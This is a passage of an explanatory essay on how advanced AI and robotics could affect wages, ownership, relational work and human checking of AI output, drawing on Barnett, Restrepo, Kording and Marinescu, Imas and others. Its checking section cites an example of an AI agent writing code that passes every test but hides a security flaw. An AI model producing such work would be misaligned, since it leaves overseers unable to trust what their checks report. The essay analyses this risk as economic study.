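Electricity is a more immediate concern. Data centres already use more than 7% of America's electricity, according to Noahpinion, and their share is growing fast. But investors can build more power stations, and solar panels in deserts or at sea don't displace farms. How long this new supply can delay a shortage depends on how efficient chips become. With today's chips, matching even the low estimate of human compute would take about three times the energy humanity now uses, so energy could run short long before innovation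 reaches any physical limit.

Another objection is that Barnett should have counted AI as capital, since more capital has raised wages for two centuries. But if AI can replace a person in every task, it competes with workers just as additional workers would, whether the model counts it as capital or labor.

A civilisation that has invented everything there is to invent would be extremely rich, so we could expect its total wealth to be enough for everyone. But that wealth might not be widely owned, so wages would still matter. They start to fall before innovation ends, as soon as technology grows too slowly to make up for the crowding.

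### Income without wages

In the thousandfold example, food becomes about five times as expensive relative to other goods, but the economy produces 501 times as much, so feeding everyone would take about a hundredth of the share of output it took before. Wages could therefore be far below subsistence even though society could easily feed everyone.

Ownership is the most direct way for people to get a share. Someone who owns land that used to bring in $1,000 a year would receive $501,000, while a tenant on the same land would have to pay that amount from half the old wage. Machine owners would do less well, because each machine's earnings would halve along with wages. To keep up, small savers would need to reinvest in more machines as the economy grew. Barnett and colleagues are therefore a little too confident that even small holdings will probably pay for a comfortable retirement, although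 faster technological progress would help.

Many people already own almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of every known society has owned little more than 5% of its wealth. They suggest a "robot dividend" modeled on Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly share ($1,884 in 2014).

Governments could do the same with compute, by owning some of it or by giving each citizen a claim they could use or rent out. In the dinner economy with ten people and 100,000 units of compute, a day's work earns 0.8 of a dinner. If the public owned 1% of the compute, each person's share would be 100 units, which would produce ten dinners a day.

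Taxes and transfers could also replace wages. Barnett and colleagues point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. But most federal revenue now comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to raise most of that money from the owners of land and machines.

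Barnett and colleagues think the owners would allow redistribution, because rich countries already redistribute a lot against the interests of the rich. Public social spending has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. But this happened while employers and governments still needed workers. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes the fear that employers and governments will have no reason to provide a good life for people they no longer need, and that autonomous weapons will make the threat of revolt less credible.

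Barnett and colleagues themselves call the risk of destitution small only for citizens of high-income democracies. A garment worker in a poor country with few data centres to tax might have to rely on the generosity of foreign voters, or on shares in foreign companies that she acquired before her wages fell.

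## Physical work as the remaining human advantage

Barnett's forecast and Restrepo's ceiling on pay both assume machines that can do both mental and physical work. If AI matches human thinking long before robots can do physical work as well as people, people will have plenty of work in the meantime. That work might even pay better, because cheap AI would make it more productive.

### Moravec's paradox

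In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that machines often struggle with what people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, and do well at what people find hard, such as logic. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement, so we don't notice how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it.

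The paradox holds even within robotics. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has, but picking up a drinks can is still difficult for robots, according to Understanding AI (2026). A running robot only has to deal with a fixed floor, while a robot that picks things up has to handle objects that behave differently when lifted, such as a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water.

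Robots also have less data to learn from. Language models learned from a huge stock of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of how people use their hands. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, engineers at the startup Physical Intelligence had to steer it through 176 successful attempts.

The price of robots has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, note that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving in price about every thirteen years.

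### Why more intelligence stops helping

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that requires a body in a particular place, including surgery and classroom teaching. In their model, AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks, while the physical sector continues to need people. Workers move freely between the two sectors until both pay the same.

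Output needs both the intelligence and physical sectors, which are gross complements. Kording gave Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but hands can only move so many books a minute. Similarly, adding intelligence to the economy can't raise output above a limit set by its physical capacity.

As evidence, they point out that computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That fits their theory, but slow adoption could also explain it, and those computers could not do most intelligence tasks by themselves.

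### Two forces on pay

Automating intelligence tasks raises output, which makes physical work more valuable. It also sends office workers into physical jobs, where they have to share a fixed stock of tools and buildings. In the baseline, pay rises when output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers, and falls when it grows by less. Their equations give these results:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Labour share |
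|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 2.96 | 0.87 | 29% |
| 60% | 76% | 3.71 | 0.84 | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 4.36 | 0.70 | 16% |

Over the first 30%, output nearly quadruples while the physical workforce a little more than triples, so wages rise by a third. After that, output grows by 47% and the physical workforce by 68%, and wages lose most of that gain, ending slightly higher than they started.

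Kording and Marinescu base several of their model's parameters on data. They set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in physical work at 0.6, a mid-range estimate for American manufacturing. They use the same figure for substitution between the physical and intelligence sectors, because nobody has measured that directly. Their figure for returns to scale in the intelligence sector comes from data on professional services, and they base the stock of physical capital on a survey in which 30% of workers needed to use their feet or legs.

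But they chose the two weights that matter most, those on physical work in total output and on capital in physical work, "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". If the weight on physical work is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation. The model therefore shows that wages could rise and then fall, but gives little reason to expect that they will. Their article for general readers, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, also says the hump "isn't a prediction".

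They do offer a warning sign. In the baseline, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is falling. (The article accidentally says "rises".)

### When AI keeps growing

In the table, the amount of AI stays fixed while AI spreads to more tasks. Kording and Marinescu also ran simulations in which AI capital keeps growing and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years.

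If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, they rise more slowly but never fall. If AI starts at its baseline level, the equations give a wage after five years of about 4.6 in the fast case and 2.1 in the slow one, compared with 0.65 before automation.

Wages would level off at about 4.8, more than seven times the starting wage. Workers' share of income would recover to about 35%. The rest would go to the owners of physical capital, because AI would be so abundant that one more unit of it would be worth almost nothing.

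In a third run, AI capital doubles every 24 months, but virtual products can replace physical ones fairly easily, as when a video call replaces a visit to the doctor. Wages dip before automation is complete and afterwards grow slowly but without limit, because physical capacity no longer holds back output.

All of these results depend on people keeping the physical jobs. One reader of the article objected that intelligence could be used to design robots and the factories to build them, so physical capacity might not stay scarce for long. Kording and Marinescu concede that robots might replace people on a large scale. They suggest relabeling the sectors in that case as a machine domain and a human domain, which would work as long as the human domain was not empty.

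They add that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour, but in Restrepo's model they would not.

### Restrepo's model with expensive physical work

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) asks what happens to Restrepo's conclusions if replicating physical work takes far more compute than replicating thought. Bara roughly estimates that a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning, while a robot needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for navigation or skilled handling.

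A higher cost alone doesn't save the labour share, which still approaches zero if compute grows without bound. Bara finds two ways for the share to stay positive:

- No amount of compute can automate some physical task that growth requires. In his version of the model, labour's share then settles at the weight of physical work in output, so if physical and cognitive work matter equally, workers keep half of all income.
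- Compute stops growing before there is enough of it to replace the people doing such a task.

In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are unusable because he treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as capacity per year. With that corrected, his other assumptions would make cognitive work automatable immediately and physical work after about six years. The example also has only about half a million full-time workers.

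### What robots can do

Robot demonstrations are often misleading because a person may be controlling the robot remotely, or engineers may have trained it only for the room shown. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain 2026, Epoch AI) reviews the evidence on fourteen tasks.

Robots are good at getting around, even in places not designed for them. They inspect underwater cables, haul ore in remote mines and deliver food in parts of several cities. Small errors rarely matter in this kind of work. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

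Robots handle objects commercially in warehouses, which owners can design around the machines. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability there is above 99%. Homes and building sites are much harder for robots. As of February 2026, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and only specialised cooking appliances had cooked a pasta dish from start to finish. Robots had made the most progress on folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, but still did these mostly in the lab. They typically took three to ten times as long as people.

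Physical Intelligence's robots managed 10 of 15 tasks that a roboticist had set as a challenge, such as peeling an orange, but succeeded only 52% of the time. In January 2026 the roboticist published a harder list, which included hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of nobody who had completed any task on it. The 88% figure in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) comes from Stanford's AI Index, but it is based on a simulated benchmark and may not match performance in real homes.

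The main obstacle for robots is transferring a skill to new objects and places. A reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse take about 40 seconds to fetch each box, and its maker had to retrain it for every new product. The company said retraining took only five minutes, which is fine for a pharmacy but would be tiresome in a home.

Better general-purpose AI could shorten the delay in automating physical work, but it won't stop motors from overheating or make a robot safe when it falls over. The AI company Anthropic tested how well its own chat models, which have no robotics training, could control robots. The score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, although none of the models could control a humanoid without a separate, pretrained system for its movements.

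### What an hour of robot work costs

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35 (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). The low figure is Roland Berger's projection, in *Humanoid robots*, of what a humanoid will cost to operate, excluding the cost of buying or leasing it. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and some early industrial users have paid more than $35. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) reports a public filing that implies about $40 an hour over five years, or $51 if the robot works only one shift a day.

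Stationary robots can be cheaper. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates that a $60,000 robot arm working 24 hours a day can do about 75% of what an assembly worker does in an eight-hour shift. The paper's energy figures imply that the arm lasts about 20,000 hours, so replacing an hour of human work would cost about $12, before repairs and supervision.

A slow robot can still produce more than a person because it doesn't take breaks. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot on a Korean production line took longer per item than a person. It would still overtake the person's total output after about an hour, because Korean workers get a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work. But somebody had to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes.

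By the hiring rule, an employer will pay a person no more than the robot's hourly cost multiplied by how many times faster the person works. This gives the following ceilings on hourly pay:

| Robot's cost per hour | Robot as fast as a person | A third as fast | A tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $6 | $20 |
| $12 | $12 | $36 | $120 |
| $35 | $35 | $105 | $350 |

At today's costs and speeds, robots put little pressure on pay for most physical work, and they put no limit on pay for jobs they can't do at all. But workers may earn much less than a robot would cost for the same work if millions of former office workers compete for these jobs. Real workers can't switch jobs as freely as those in Kording and Marinescu's model, so existing electricians might do very well for a while, and former accountants might crowd into jobs that take a week to learn.

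### How long the advantage could last

Physical skill is probably a temporary advantage. For it to last forever, some essential physical task would have to stay impossible for machines, or something would have to limit the number of robots permanently. Human bodies already do all of these tasks, so it would be surprising if no machine ever could. (Some jobs that need a body, such as nursing, may also last because patients want a person.)

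The delay could still be long. Self-driving cars took more than a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to robotaxi services in a limited number of cities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says he has rarely seen a new technology get from a lab demonstration into a deployed robot in less than ten years.

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Most of these robots don't replace workers yet. Over 60% of those shipped in the first half were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 18%, or about 4,000 robots, went to manufacturing and logistics.

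IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030. A robot that works around the clock at a third of human speed does as much work as one person on an eight-hour shift. If 30% of America's roughly 160 million workers do physical jobs, 510,000 such robots could replace about 1% of them. But if shipments kept tripling every year, as they are on course to do in 2026, they would pass 50 million a year by 2033, enough to replace all of America's physical workers. Forecasts of the delay depend heavily on how long this growth continues and whether the robots can do the work by then.

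As robots get cheaper and faster, the most that employers will pay people for physical work will fall. If robots eventually match human speed at $2 an hour, no employer with access to them will pay a person more than that for the same work. That wage would not cover rent in most rich countries. Employers in poor countries would have less reason to switch, since many people there already work for less than $2 an hour. Those workers' jobs might last longest, unless factories elsewhere that use robots can undercut their employers.

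## Work that customers want a person to do

Even a robot that costs $2 an hour can't replace a worker whose customers insist on a person. A congregation may want a human priest, and parents may want a human teacher for their child however good the software gets. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) defines the *relational sector* as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. Imas includes nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and tailors. In *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he calls artists and performers "red herrings" and says baristas are a better example.

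Machines that could replace baristas have existed for years, and for some of that time Starbucks cut staff and automated its shops. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. This is weak evidence that customers want a human barista, since ceramic cups and better seats don't require a person, and Starbucks still plans to expand its use of AI wherever that helps its staff.

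Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, though he thinks workers' share of income may well shrink. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have grown by making commodities for rich ones.

### Why spending might shift towards people

As food got cheaper, Americans moved their spending to other things, and the share of workers who farmed fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. Imas expects the same to happen with everything AI makes cheap, for two reasons that people often confuse.

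*Baumol's cost disease* is the rising relative price of work whose productivity does not grow. Suppose a shirt and a haircut both cost $10 and people buy one haircut for every shirt. If machines reduce the price of a shirt to $1 and people still buy one haircut per shirt, haircuts rise from 50% to 91% of their spending on the two.

The *income effect* can occur without any change in relative prices. A household with $100 might buy five shirts and five haircuts at $10 each. If its income doubles, it might buy seven shirts and thirteen haircuts, because it already has most of the shirts it wants. The share of its spending that goes to haircuts then rises from 50% to 65%.

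Imas relies mainly on the income effect, the change in what people buy as they get richer. He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to this effect. Thompson and colleagues, who include Lashkari, use the same study to criticise Restrepo, whose model rules out the income effect by assuming constant returns in consumption as well as production.

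Baumol's effect may also raise pay less than it used to. Barbers earn far more than they did a century ago, though they cut hair hardly any faster, because their employers had to pay enough to keep them from leaving for factories and offices. If machines take over factory and office work, barbers will have no better-paid jobs to move to. Their employers won't have to match other wages, so any rise in barbers' pay would have to come from demand for haircuts alone.

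Rich households already spend more on services that involve people. In a 2022 American survey cited by Imas, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer likewise finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

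But these figures don't show that the customers wanted a person. A family that hires a tutor may only want better grades, which until recently meant paying a human. Imas's estimate that relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans has the same problem, because it includes everyone who works in education, care, hospitality and similar fields. He admitted to Patel in June 2026 that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how much extra they would pay to keep a human in each part of a job.

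### Experiments with exclusive goods

Imas thinks people will always want more relational goods, because part of the appeal is having something that others want and can't have. Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this motive with real money in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*.

In the first experiment, 118 people in a laboratory could bid for a T-shirt that was hard to get elsewhere. The price was random, so nobody had a reason to bid less than the shirt was worth to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from bidding. The median bid among the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could bid.

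In another experiment, 100 people bid online for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The median bid was $4 if everyone could buy the print and $6 if a random 40% could not. (Imas's essay says the median "nearly doubles", but the paper reports a 50% increase.) About half the participants bid more when others were excluded, and 22% bid less.

Another experiment, with 446 people, suggests why. Some bidders knew the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. When the number of others who might miss out rose from one to three, these bidders added 68 cents to an average bid of $3.67. Bidders who knew the others wanted the print less did not raise their bids.

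None of these experiments involved AI, but Imas describes a later one with Graelin Mandel that did. People bid for art prints made with different amounts of AI involvement. They valued human-made art 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and AI-generated art 21% more. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as endlessly reproducible, even if there is only one copy. However, he gave Patel a different account of the result, saying that the comparison was between one copy and 500, and that for AI-made prints there was "no difference".

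Exclusivity can make a few people's work very valuable, but it is a poor basis for employing millions. If everyone could have the print, it would lose the appeal the experiments measured, and patients don't usually value a nurse more when other patients go without one.

The argument applies to nurses and baristas only if people value human attention itself. *The handmade effect*, a 2015 study by Fuchs and colleagues, provides evidence closer to this. According to the summary in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), the study found that people prefer handmade goods partly because they believe the goods contain the maker's love. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for differences in perceived uniqueness, effort, quality and expense. In principle, an artisan can sell a thousand handmade bowls without making any of them less lovingly.

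### What people choose when the machine is good

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans than for AI-generated work. In experiments at Columbia Business School, people valued art 62% less when it was labeled as AI-made. The six experiments involved 2,965 participants but ended in 2023, and AI art has improved a great deal since.

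Outside experiments, buyers often have no reliable label showing whether a person or AI made something. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures came from AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People thought a human had made their own favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. This gap appeared whether the favourite came from a human or from AI. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked a favourite that AI had made.

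It isn't clear whether people like pictures more when they think a human made them, or whether they assume that a human made the pictures they like. Either way, sellers of machine-made pictures can charge the premium for human work whenever buyers have to guess who made a picture. Human artists therefore need proof of origin that customers trust.

However, a label is worth money only if people act on it. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Human designers gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions and played the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model gave the same coding agent one instruction and did not test the result.

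In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, but only 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, also lost to the AI, but by a smaller margin. Both groups had expected to win until they read the AI's idea.

Labeling each game as designed by a human or an AI made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed the games and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. Buyers remembered the labels correctly 92.8% of the time, so they hadn't overlooked them.

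This is good evidence that a human designer's name adds little to the price of a cheap digital product, though it doesn't rule out a small premium. The reported figures are compatible with a premium of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the price of a human-designed game. The human designers also used AI to write their games, so buyers were never offered a fully human product. And playing a stranger's game for a minute is very different from spending years with the same teacher. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that familiarity between producers and customers might create a preference that a label does not.

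Evidence from real services is harder to interpret. Bana's *AI-Enabled Job Markets and Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers on a recruitment platform. When the platform disclosed that AI was involved in its job recommendations, participation fell by 27.4%, from about 8.8% to 6.4% of jobseekers. Some may have disliked dealing with AI, but others may have expected it to change their chances, for instance by sending more competitors to the same jobs.

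### Pay without a compute ceiling

In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them. This limit doesn't apply when being human is part of the product, because no amount of compute can replicate that.

Restrepo defends his assumption that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly, was always available and never got tired. He also asks whether parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

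The example of the sick child is persuasive because the parents want a cure. It is less persuasive for a football match or a funeral, where human participation is much of what people are paying for. Plenty of work is in between, and there the most a customer will pay a person is

price of the AI version + extra the customer would pay for a human.

If a robot haircut costs $2 and a customer would pay $15 extra for a human barber, the barber can charge up to $17. Better machines can reduce the $2 to almost nothing, but they don't directly affect the $15, which may grow as the customer gets richer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, the extra amount people would pay for a human was close to zero.

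Without a compute ceiling, pay depends on how much customers spend and how many people compete for the work. Suppose the owners of the compute in the dinner economy will accept only human singers. All ten workers can sing equally well, and any of them can instead earn 0.8 of a dinner a day making wine.

| Owners' income, in dinners a day | Share they spend on singers | Total paid to singers | Daily pay per worker |
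|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10 |

One dinner a day of spending on singing supports little more than one full-time singer. Everyone else makes wine, and competition keeps the singer's pay at 0.8 dinners a day. When the owners spend 100 dinners a day, all ten workers sing and earn ten dinners each. Singers' pay rises tenfold between the second row and the last, even though the share spent on them falls by nine tenths.

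If only two of the ten could sing well enough, each would earn 50 dinners and the other eight would still earn 0.8. With a hundred equally good singers instead of ten, each would earn one dinner.

The writer Jasmine Sun argues that relational jobs will pay badly and serve mainly the very rich. The table shows how pay could end up low. Imas reassures people who aren't creative that they don't need to be Picasso, but millions of displaced workers can compete for a job that needs no rare talent. Licences or long training might keep pay up for some of them, but they would shut others out.

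Customers' time also limits demand for this work. An hour of a therapist's or personal trainer's work takes an hour of the client's time. If everyone worked eight hours a day in one-to-one services, the average person would also have to receive eight hours of them a day. If only a few rich people could afford these services, each would need an enormous household staff. This limit doesn't apply to the whole sector, because cooks and tailors can work while the customer does something else. Imas concedes that time constrains demand, but thinks demand can grow a long way before reaching that limit.

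Higher pay also might not cover the cost of living, because in Barnett's equation rents rise as fast as output. From the second row of the table to the last, rents would rise a hundredfold while singers' pay rose tenfold, so a singer could afford to rent only a tenth as much land. Relational workers' pay can keep up with rents only if customers keep spending the same share of their income on relational work.

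### Whether the demand will last

Trammell doubts that customers will spend a large share of their money on work they want a person to do. He asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist in 1400 predicting the effects of automation. The economist might expect people to get all the horses, yurts and yoghurt they could want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has remained negligible.

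Trammell made a related criticism in a comment on Imas's essay. At any given time, he wrote, the rich spend more than the poor on human performance and craft, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer without spending a larger share on performers. What today's billionaires buy may therefore be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich, because new machine-made goods will exist by then.

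Imas replied to Patel that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. Doctors now spend much of their day on paperwork and phone calls. Even if AI takes over all of that work, patients may still pay for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. In his essay, he also argues that artisans lost business to factories when most households were too poor to pay extra for craft, and that demand for craft could return once necessities are cheap.

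Trammell's history is better evidence about the share of income than about pay. Singers can get richer while their share stays tiny, as in the table, but in the past they could also take other well-paid work. He accepts that the share could rise instead. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines can produce more of them, human work will come to make up most spending.

Patel raised the separate problem that money leaves the human economy. People who sell services to each other also buy things from machines, which don't buy human services in return. The richest people also leave most of their money unspent. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, so in the long run they could own nearly everything and spend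 almost none of it on human work.

Imas answered that rich people will consume more if returns on investment fall, and that tycoons have historically ended up building libraries. Patel pointed out that they did so because they were going to die, and Imas agreed that much longer lives would change his argument. Tycoons' heirs have often squandered their inheritance, which has also helped return the money to the rest of the economy.

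Tastes might change as well. The Yale economist Jason Abaluck expects future generations to care less about having a human involved. Imas gave Patel an evolutionary reason to doubt this, which is that people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But tastes can change within one generation, much faster than evolution works. People who insist on a human spouse may also be happy to have a robot make their coffee.

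Noah Smith, who thinks people could keep their jobs for other reasons, regards the human touch argument as little more than a sales pitch by AI companies. Imas now works for Google DeepMind, but that doesn't change what customers want. His affiliation is a reason to give more weight to how people spend their own money than to anyone's forecast, and that evidence is mixed so far.

### Temporary and lasting roles

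Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, listed the roles that might remain for people after AGI. He separated temporary barriers to automation from reasons that are fundamentally about people:

| Temporary barriers | Lasting human-centred roles |
|---|---|
| Delays in producing and adopting the technology | Authentic human connection |
| Knowledge that nobody has written down | Human identity in sport and the arts |
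| Trust in people and a belief that they are better | Religious beliefs and practices |
| Laws and regulations | Alignment and oversight of AI |

Whether a job stays with humans can depend on why customers prefer a human. A patient who sees a human doctor because she thinks humans make better diagnoses may switch once AI has a clearly better record. One who wants somebody to sit with her while she takes in bad news has less reason to switch. Surveys that only measure whether people prefer a human doctor can't distinguish between these patients, even though they could make opposite choices as AI improves.

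Trammell told Patel that reserving the work of judges, jurors and legislators for humans is probably temporary, because societies with more efficient AI-run institutions would tend to outcompete the rest. Korinek lists oversight of AI as lasting human work, but that depends on people choosing to stay in charge and being able to do the job.

Of the other lasting roles, only human connection could plausibly employ a large part of the population, since few people can make a living from sport, art or religion. Many workers would have to move into it from offices and factories, and Imas told Lichtenberg that his hopeful scenario depends on how fast they have to move. If automation outpaces retraining, the people who lose their jobs will also stop buying services from human workers, such as coffee from baristas.

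## Judgement, checking and coordination

Korinek counts overseeing AI among the lasting human roles. Many people who expect machines to outperform humans at every individual task also expect humans to direct the machines, check their work and combine it into something useful. Employers would pay for this even if customers didn't care whether a person was involved. The person doesn't have to be better than the machine at the work itself, just as a football manager doesn't have to be good enough to play for the team.

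### Checking what machines produce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI agents can carry out most work, the scarcest resource will be people's capacity to check it. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience.

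A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Someone who vouches for the investment is responsible for it all that time, even if they read the paperwork in an afternoon. Experience lowers the cost of vouching because experts can often tell early how an investment will turn out, though they also charge more.

A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than a worker. It pays someone to check the result only if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it.

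| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is cheaper | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
| The person is cheaper | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. For example, an agent might write code that passes every test but contains a security flaw that stays hidden for years. A firm that uses the code without checking it saves money immediately, while others may bear much of the damage, so using unchecked code can be profitable. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of work to grow because compute can increase much faster than the time experts have to check it.

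Work that is far easier to check than to do, such as finding a mathematical proof, creates few jobs for human checkers because software can often do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues count any check that is a measurement, such as running a test on code, as work that machines can do. People are left with the checks that nobody has yet worked out how to reduce to measurements, and there could be fewer of those every year.

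### What checking is worth

The core model takes wages and checking budgets as given, so it doesn't show what checkers would earn. An hour of checking is worth roughly

items checked × share with a mistake × share of mistakes caught × cost of a mistake.

Suppose a lawyer checks three AI-drafted contracts an hour and catches nine in ten mistakes. If 5% of the contracts contain a mistake that would cost the client $10,000, an hour of her checking is worth $1,350. If the AI improves until only 0.1% do, her hour is worth $27. Having the AI draft more contracts doesn't change the value of her hour, although it could create work for more lawyers.

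Checkers therefore earn the most while AI is good enough to use but still makes expensive mistakes. As AI improves, their pay can stay high only if firms trust it with bigger decisions. If each mistake cost $1 million, an hour of the lawyer's checking would be worth $2,700 even at the lower error rate.

A second AI could do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because two systems with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 contracts and 100 contain a mistake. An AI checker that misses one mistake in ten leaves 10. If it shares the drafter's blind spots and misses eight in ten, it leaves 80, and a person who can spot those is very valuable. But firms can buy a checker that another company trained differently, and people have shared blind spots too. Two of the paper's examples of failed checking, the financial products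 behind the 2008 crash and the drug thalidomide, did not involve AI.

Someone also has to pay when checking misses a mistake. If the law makes firms pay for their AI's failures, Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to start selling guaranteed results instead of software. If it doesn't, firms will check less, since they would bear the full cost of checking but only part of the harm from mistakes.

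However, a guarantee is worth no more than the guarantor can pay, so a bookkeeper with $5,000 in savings can't usefully guarantee an airline's accounts. The paper suggests the best experts may cluster in a few companies with enough capital to cover the losses. Those experts could earn a great deal, but much of the reward for bearing risk would go to whoever owns the capital.

### Why the advantage may not last

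Catalini and colleagues see three roles for people in such an economy: checking and guaranteeing AI's work, settling conflicts between values, and acting where nobody has enough data to estimate the odds. They describe these roles as "each powerful, each precarious", partly because AI may destroy the expertise they require.

The *Missing Junior Loop* is a name for what happens when AI takes over beginners' work. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work themselves, and in one model of the loop, no amount of study can fully replace that practice. If practice stopped and expertise wore away at 5% a year, half would be gone in about 14 years. Simulations could replace the lost practice, perhaps teaching people better than the old apprenticeships did. But if a simulator reproduces a task perfectly, AI can also learn the task from it.

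The *Codifier's Curse* affects people who are already experts. Each time they correct an AI, they create a training example that helps it work without them. An expert who refuses to make corrections gains little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge.

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that if AI can record that knowledge and process it centrally, there is less reason to leave decisions to those people.

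The shortage of newcomers pushes experts' pay up by making them scarcer, while the loss of their secrets pushes it down by making them easier to replace. Senior checkers could be very well paid for a decade even as their profession disappears.

### Teams of people against copies of an AI

People might also keep their jobs because they work well together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms that can employ people, AI or both. It distinguishes *competence*, how good a firm's workers are at its tasks, from *coordination*, which determines how well output holds up as the firm grows.

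Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, or (9,1), and writers are the reverse, (1,9). Coordinators score (1,1) but are good at helping others work together. The product needs both skills, so weakness in one holds back the whole firm:

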